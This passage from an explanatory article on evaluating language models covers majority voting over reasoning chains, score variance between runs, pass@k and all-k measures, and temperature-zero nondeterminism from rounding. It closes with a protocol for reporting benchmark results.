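Suppose five of the eight chains are wrong and their answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 1 if all five answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. The next table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong chains. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
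|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If switching reasoning on made no difference, ten rises would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons involve only two models and four of the differences are too uncertain to be evidence on their own.

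On the mathematics benchmarks, where an answer can be almost any number, the models also produced far fewer different answers with reasoning on. Qwen3-8B gave 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models used all the options in both cases, but they concentrated more of their errors on one option when reasoning was on.

A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so its remaining errors come from harder problems, where it might repeat errors anyway. Althoubi therefore reran the comparison using only problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before this restriction.

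### Why voting still helps reasoning models

On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both in the four set-ups with reasoning and in the four without. It added 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 points without. Repeated errors should make voting less useful, but the smaller gain with reasoning doesn't show that they did, because those set-ups had fewer errors to fix.

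Althoubi explains this by a second, opposing effect. Reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which the spread of errors matters. If most of the eight chains are right, the vote is right regardless of how the errors are spread. For the two Qwen3 models, the share of problems with three or fewer right chains averaged 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it, and reasoning lowered the share in all ten comparisons.

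On problems where only a minority of chains were right, voting still gave the right answer 14.4% of the time without reasoning and 9.8% with it. Three right chains out of eight can win if the other five split two, two and one among different wrong answers. The difference fits the idea that voting works less well when wrong chains agree with each other, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

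Agreement was still useful with reasoning on. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.952 and 0.869 with reasoning off. Guessing is part of what limits it on multiple-choice tests, because no score based on the model's own output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right. If each answer was either reliably correct or a random guess among the four options, about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

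### Adding confidence to the vote

If wrong chains agree on an answer, a vote that gives more weight to confident chains might still find the right one. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the vote with each of the eight set-ups on each of the five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as token entropy, log-probability, chain length and the number of hedging words, and from a trained combination of them. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the combinations beat a plain vote.

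Even before the correction, only five combinations showed a significant difference, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

One of these signals, the number of hedging words, mostly reflected chain length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

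In the trained combination for Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability at the answer token counted in favour of an answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. It counted against the answer in all four set-ups with reasoning. Althoubi suggests that after a long chain, this probability shows how firmly the chain has settled on an answer, and that among hard problems a firm choice is more often a bad sign. The reversal didn't occur for Qwen3-32B, where a higher log-probability counted against the answer in both modes, strongly with reasoning and weakly without.

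These results apply to votes of eight chains from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Althoubi tested only weighting, so a method that discards or rewrites chains could still do better. Iwase and colleagues' prefix consistency, for example, improved voting, but it obtains new information by sampling a second ending for each chain.

### Voting on hard questions

Voting across chains can raise average accuracy even when it lowers expected accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one chain with that of a 64-chain vote on every GPQA-Diamond question. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

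Voting can raise average accuracy on a test while lowering it on most of the questions. Suppose a test has six questions with a solve rate of 0.2 and a popular wrong answer, and four with a solve rate of 0.6. One chain per question gets 36% right on average. A majority vote over many chains gets the six wrong and the four right, for an average of 40%. Accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the six questions but rises by 40 points on each of the other four.

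Agreement among a model's chains was no guide to which questions to leave out of the vote. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's chains agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its chains disagreed widely. Llama was close to guessing on this test, so Qwen's result is more informative. Bahuguna also tried accepting the answer early if at least six of the first eight chains agreed, and voting with all 64 otherwise. This used fewer samples but never changed average accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

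Stronger models repeat their errors too. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and others that gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, each phrased in several equivalent ways. The models got about nine in ten right. For 60% of their errors, the answers were at least 80% consistent across wordings, and most of those errors were identical in every wording.

Chains sampled independently can still agree on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often a model prefers each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement between chains in cases where the vote chose a wrong answer. The chains agreed because each was sampled from the same distribution, which favored that answer.

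For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, simple preferences accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder may come from how the data was collected, since the chains came from someone else's experiment, whose temperatures were not recorded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

### Overriding the vote

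A user who distrusts a majority vote can look for a reason to replace its answer. Ma and Zhang tested this on 150 recent competition problems with three open reasoning models (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, November 2026). A vote of 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 chains had the right answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the chains in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among the 16 answers would fail in the other 57%.

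Ma and Zhang therefore generated eight new responses and replaced the vote's answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. They counted *rescues*, where a right answer replaced a wrong one, and *regressions*, where the reverse happened. If there are R rescues and D regressions among N cases, accuracy changes by

(R − D) / N

New chains from the same model hardly changed anything. They usually confirmed the vote, and when the vote was wrong, they mostly failed to agree on any answer. When the rule required seven or eight of them to agree, they never overrode the vote.

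It worked better to have the same model write programs and then run them. With five of eight programs in agreement, there were 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. With six, there were 2.59 rescues and no regressions, so accuracy rose by about 2.6 points. Writing programs gave the model a different way to reach an answer and meant it didn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

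A second, more accurate model produced the most rescues, up to 9.04 per 100 cases. But no combination was clearly better than using the more accurate model alone. When the original vote came from the weakest of the three models, taking a vote among the second model's eight responses gave higher accuracy than using them to correct the original vote.

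## What one run per question measures

Developers and researchers usually test a model by running each benchmark question once and reporting the share it answers correctly. With greedy decoding, a question that is rerun will mostly get the same result, right or wrong. With sampling, each result is a random draw, and the probability that it is right is the question's solve rate.

A greedy run shows only whether one particular chain reaches the right answer, so it doesn't estimate the solve rate. As the example with methods A and B showed, greedy decoding can fail on a question that most sampled chains get right, or succeed on one that most get wrong. A single sampled chain is also a very rough guide to the solve rate on its question, since it can only score 0 or 1. But over many questions the errors partly cancel out, so the score of a sampled run is a noisy estimate of the average solve rate.

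### How much a score moves between runs

Suppose a test has n questions, and question i has solve rate qᵢ. Count a sampled chain as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average result for the question is qᵢ. The result is 1 − qᵢ above this average with probability qᵢ, and qᵢ below it with probability 1 − qᵢ, so its variance is

qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)² + (1 − qᵢ)qᵢ² = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

If the chains for different questions are independent, their variances add up. The score is the sum of the results divided by n, so its standard deviation from run to run is

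√(Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / n

Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to this sum. The next table gives the sum for an invented test of 30 questions, the same number as in a year's AIME.

| Questions | Solve rate | Expected right answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |

The average score is 16 out of 30, or 53.3%, and the standard deviation is √3 / 30, or 5.8 percentage points. About 96% of runs score between 43% and 63%. Two teams could test the same model and report 47% and 60% without either making a mistake. Averaging the scores of K chains per question divides the standard deviation by √K, so 16 chains reduce it to 1.4 points.

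A perfectly repeatable greedy run has none of this noise, but its score can be far from the 53.3% average. It gets the first 10 questions right and the next 8 wrong, and each of the other 12 could be right or wrong. Its score could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 73%, and rerunning it would give the same score.

Real scores vary by about as much as the formula predicts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested saved versions of a model on AIME 2024 with three random seeds, using 32 chains per problem each time. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points. The formula gives 1.0 points for the invented test with 32 chains.

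The formula gives the most noise when every solve rate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points for 30 questions and 7.9 for 40. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 questions. If the questions are independent, 15 points is too large to be a standard deviation and is more likely to be the gap between the best and worst runs. The paper's advice to average over several seeds holds either way, because one question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that comparing models on AIME 2025 with one run each can easily mislead.

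Scores tend to vary less between runs when a benchmark has more questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation reached 4.2 points for one model.

### Which questions are on the test

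Rerunning a test can't show how the score would change with different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this uncertainty from the noise between runs. For a question picked at random, the two parts add up:

total variance = variance of the solve rates + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

In the invented test, the solve rates have a variance of 0.149 and the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.100. Dividing each by 30, taking the square root and multiplying by 100 gives the uncertainty each contributes to the score, in percentage points.

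| Chains per question | From sampling | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Going from 1 chain per question to 16 removes most of the sampling noise but only about a fifth of the total uncertainty. Beyond 16 chains, only adding more questions reduces the uncertainty much.

Greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total uncertainty either. If the greedy score is also 53.3%, the uncertainty is again 9.1 points, all from the choice of questions. Wang saw this on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

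A steady greedy score can look more certain than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that read images and video, reran Qwen3-VL-8B with greedy decoding on three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. It warns against using these figures to judge whether one model beats another, because they leave out variation from the choice of questions.

Much of that second uncertainty cancels when two models answer the same questions, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Write A and B for the two models' results on a random question. The variance of the difference is

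Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term grows as the models succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang estimates how large a gap has to be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before it counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The figures are for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems.

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Compare the two overall scores, one run each | 11 points |
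| Compare the two overall scores, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, one run each | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that sampling usually added more noise to these question-by-question comparisons than the choice of questions did. Extra chains per question therefore help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's score.

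### What a model can reach and what a user can rely on

An average solve rate of 50% can describe very different models. One might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest, while another might solve every question half the time. Two further measures tell them apart. For a question with solve rate q,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

is the probability that at least one of k sampled chains is right, and

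all-k success = qᵏ

is the probability that all of them are. Some papers write the second as pass^k. With a solve rate of 0.5 and k = 5, pass@5 is 97% and all-5 success is 3%. A test's score is the average over its questions.

| Solve rates on a 30-question test | One chain | pass@5 | All-5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 questions at 1, 15 at 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 at 1, 8 at 0, 12 at 0.5 | 53% | 72% | 35% |
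| 30 at 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Pass@k measures what a model can achieve when a check, such as software tests or a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt. Without such a check, a high pass@k is of little use to the user. Pass@k also rewards guessing, as Joshi and colleagues' 16-chain score does. All-k success measures what a user can rely on when nobody checks the output, for example when one program passes it straight to another.

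In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each AI agent ten times on every issue in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. An agent here is a model plus a program that lets it search files and run commands. The model DeepSWE-preview, running in the program R2E-Gym, fixed 34.4% of the issues in one attempt on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A stronger combination, Devstral-2 in a simpler program called nano-agent, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, reports that scores were typically between a third and a half as high when it required success in all three attempts instead of any one.

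Testers don't know q and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. With c successes in N runs, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

all-k success ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting c/N = 0.2 into the earlier formula would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

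If none of the runs succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true solve rate may still be above zero. If a question's solve rate is 0.1, all ten runs will fail about 35% of the time.

The runs also have to be separate, complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring error in which each unit test for one program is counted as a separate attempt. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, even though it doesn't work. Most of the paper's data are synthetic, so they don't show how common the error is.

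### Why temperature zero doesn't repeat exactly

A second run at temperature zero should reproduce the first one token for token, but it often doesn't because the scores the model computes differ slightly between runs.

The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well.

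A graphics processor (GPU) splits the model's long sums into parts. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the *batch size*, which is how many requests the GPUs process together. On a public service, the other requests in the batch come from other people.

These tiny changes matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each set-up, so every later token depended on a different text.

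In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when they ran the same prompts in different batches. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Rounding can therefore change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, but it will almost never stop a chain from choosing a wrong digit that has a probability of 0.96.

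Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects benchmark scores. They ran four models greedily in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. FP32 is a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
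|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15, is about what the standard deviation would be if rounding made the result on each of the 30 AIME problems a coin toss. A few odd runs probably inflated it. Among the three set-ups with four L40S GPUs, the standard deviation was 13.5 points, so the best and worst runs differed by at least seven problems. In the other three groups of set-ups, it was between 3.3 and 5.8 points. Rounding clearly changes greedy scores on small tests, but the 9-point figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

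The two reasoning models varied more than the other two on both tests. Their chains are much longer, so there are more places where a near-tie can occur. Their AIME responses also varied widely in length, with an average standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 100 to 200 for the other models. Looping may explain part of this, since both reasoning models often looped in Pipis and colleagues' greedy AIME runs. A chain that loops in one set-up but not another would differ in length by thousands of tokens.

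With BF16, nearly all of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH500 chains differed across the 12 set-ups, and the first difference came after 65 tokens on average. Only a few percent differed with FP32, but it doubles the memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, *LayerCast*, stores the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as repeatable.

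They also report that rounding makes sampled scores less stable, but the evidence for this is weaker. On AIME, the BF16 averages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 chains per problem and 0.4 points with 64. For the invented 30-question test, ordinary sampling alone would give 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Rounding can stop a fixed seed from reproducing the same chains, but these figures don't show that it adds noise beyond that of ordinary sampling.

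In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues reported similar variation for coding agents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ten runs on all 500 issues, first at the temperature each model's developers suggest and then at temperature 0.

| Model and agent program | Suggested temperature | Score there | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0% | 20.4 ± 1.0% |
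| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5% | 19.2 ± 1.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4% | 22.3 ± 1.8% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1% | 63.8 ± 1.6% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5% | 35.4 ± 1.7% |

Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the suggested temperature. Possible causes include rounding and differences in the results or speed of an agent's commands. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

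Averaging reruns at temperature 0 still doesn't give the solve rate at a higher temperature. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the average would be 11 points below the solve rate at temperature 1.0. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the higher score to random exploration, but looping at temperature 0 could also produce such a gap.

### The same question in other words

Even a perfectly repeatable greedy run tests only one wording of each question. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much results depend on the wording. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword the questions in six benchmarks and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with those judgments on 97% to 98% of the pairs they checked. Each question typically had seven to ten versions, and between 18 and 21 models answered all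 of them using greedy decoding.

Faghih and colleagues define a question's *accessibility* as the share of its versions that a model gets right. They call the spread of these shares over a benchmark the model's *accessibility profile*. The table gives the median across models. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Depends on the wording |
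|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

One failure under greedy decoding is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. On GSM8K, the median model solved at least one other version of 64% of the questions it had failed in the original wording. It also failed at least one other version of 18% of the questions it had originally solved.

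Rounding explains little of this. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the greedy GSM8K runs for four models with identical settings, only 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed. In a smaller study, they compared rewording with resampling at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions differed in correctness 6.6% of the time between two samples of the same wording and 17.2% of the time between two wordings. Five attempts with different wordings were also more likely than five samples of one wording to include at least one success, and less likely to all succeed. Pass@k and all-k success measured on a single wording therefore understate what a model can solve and overstate how reliably it does so.

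When two models have nearly the same average, the one that is better at getting at least one of five wordings right can be worse at getting all five right. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within two points and found this pattern in 62 of them.

The count is less surprising than it sounds. For a question with accessibility a, the chance of at least one success in two random wordings and the chance of two successes add up to

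1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a

If two models have exactly the same average, the one that is ahead on the first measure must be behind on the second by the same amount. With five wordings, the trade-off is inexact but in the same direction. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 11 of the pairs, both gaps were larger than two points, and in 8 of those both were statistically significant.

The largest case was on MMLU, where Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average, but Llama-3-8B was 10.0 points better at getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini led the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B by 9.6 points at getting all five right and trailed it by 6.8 points at getting at least one right.

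Across six sizes of Qwen3, switching on reasoning lowered average MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points, but it lowered the share of questions that the models got right in every wording by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, that share rose by more than accuracy did.

One model wrote the rewordings, and real users may phrase things differently. Testing more versions of each question could raise the share of questions whose result depends on the wording, but not lower it.

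### The case for scoring greedy runs

Greedy scoring needs no choice of seed or top-p, and it's the usual way to score static leaderboards, so new results are comparable with old ones. Researchers can also use it in controlled experiments to rule out random sampling as an explanation for differences between test set-ups, as Parupudi (2026) did in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. And if an application will run at temperature zero, a greedy test measures the setting its users will get.

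One greedy run per question takes much less compute than 16 sampled runs, but about the same as one sampled run, so saving compute is a weaker argument for greedy decoding than it seems. On a test of 500 questions, one sampled run per question estimates the average solve rate at the temperature people will use, with sampling noise of at most 2.2 points.

Parupudi's own results show that a model's score can vary widely even at a fixed temperature. The study ran 12 open models greedily on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the way the program read the answer. Gemma4-31B scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. The biggest difference came from whether the program read the answer from the model's text or took the option with the highest probability. Four models came first in at least one set-up, although two of them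 did so only once and by three questions or fewer. Two greedy scores are comparable only if they come from the same set-up.

Greedy scoring can also mislead about models that people run at other temperatures, as DeepSWE-preview's results show. Some hosted models no longer offer greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs when the budget allows, and using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

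### One chain and a whole procedure

Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. The chance of guessing a correct proof is practically zero, and accepting the proof doesn't require estimating how the model would do on similar problems.

Leading mathematical results of 2026 came from procedures that use far more than one chain of thought. The Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a computer has checked the proof.

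Sampling many chains and checking each one by computer can succeed where a single chain fails. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one chain out of 1,000. A test with one sampled chain would almost always record a failure, and greedy decoding would probably fail every time. But if the model makes 10,000 independent attempts and a computer can recognise a correct proof, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

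A single-chain score measures how a model performs when it gets one chain of thought per question. The same model can score very differently when it retries with a checker, votes over several chains, or runs as several agents that share their work.

### A reporting protocol

The following steps cost little beyond the extra runs.

1. Name the exact model version and the date, and give the temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt and method of reading the answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware should add the number format, GPU type and batch size.
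2. Sample at the temperature that users will get. Run a 30-question test at least 16 times. If the only result is one greedy run, label it as that.
3. Report the average score with two separate uncertainties, one for sampling and one for the choice of questions.
4. To compare two models, give both the same questions and analyse the differences question by question. Decide the number of runs in advance. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.
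5. Report pass@k if a checker will select the answer, and all-k success if users will depend on every answer. State k and the number of runs behind the estimate.
6. Test more than one wording. Faghih and colleagues found that two wordings of half the questions, which cost the same as one ordinary run, estimated average accessibility about as well as ordinary accuracy on five of their six benchmarks.
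7. Count the responses that looped or hit the token limit separately from wrong answers, and publish the result of every run on every question.
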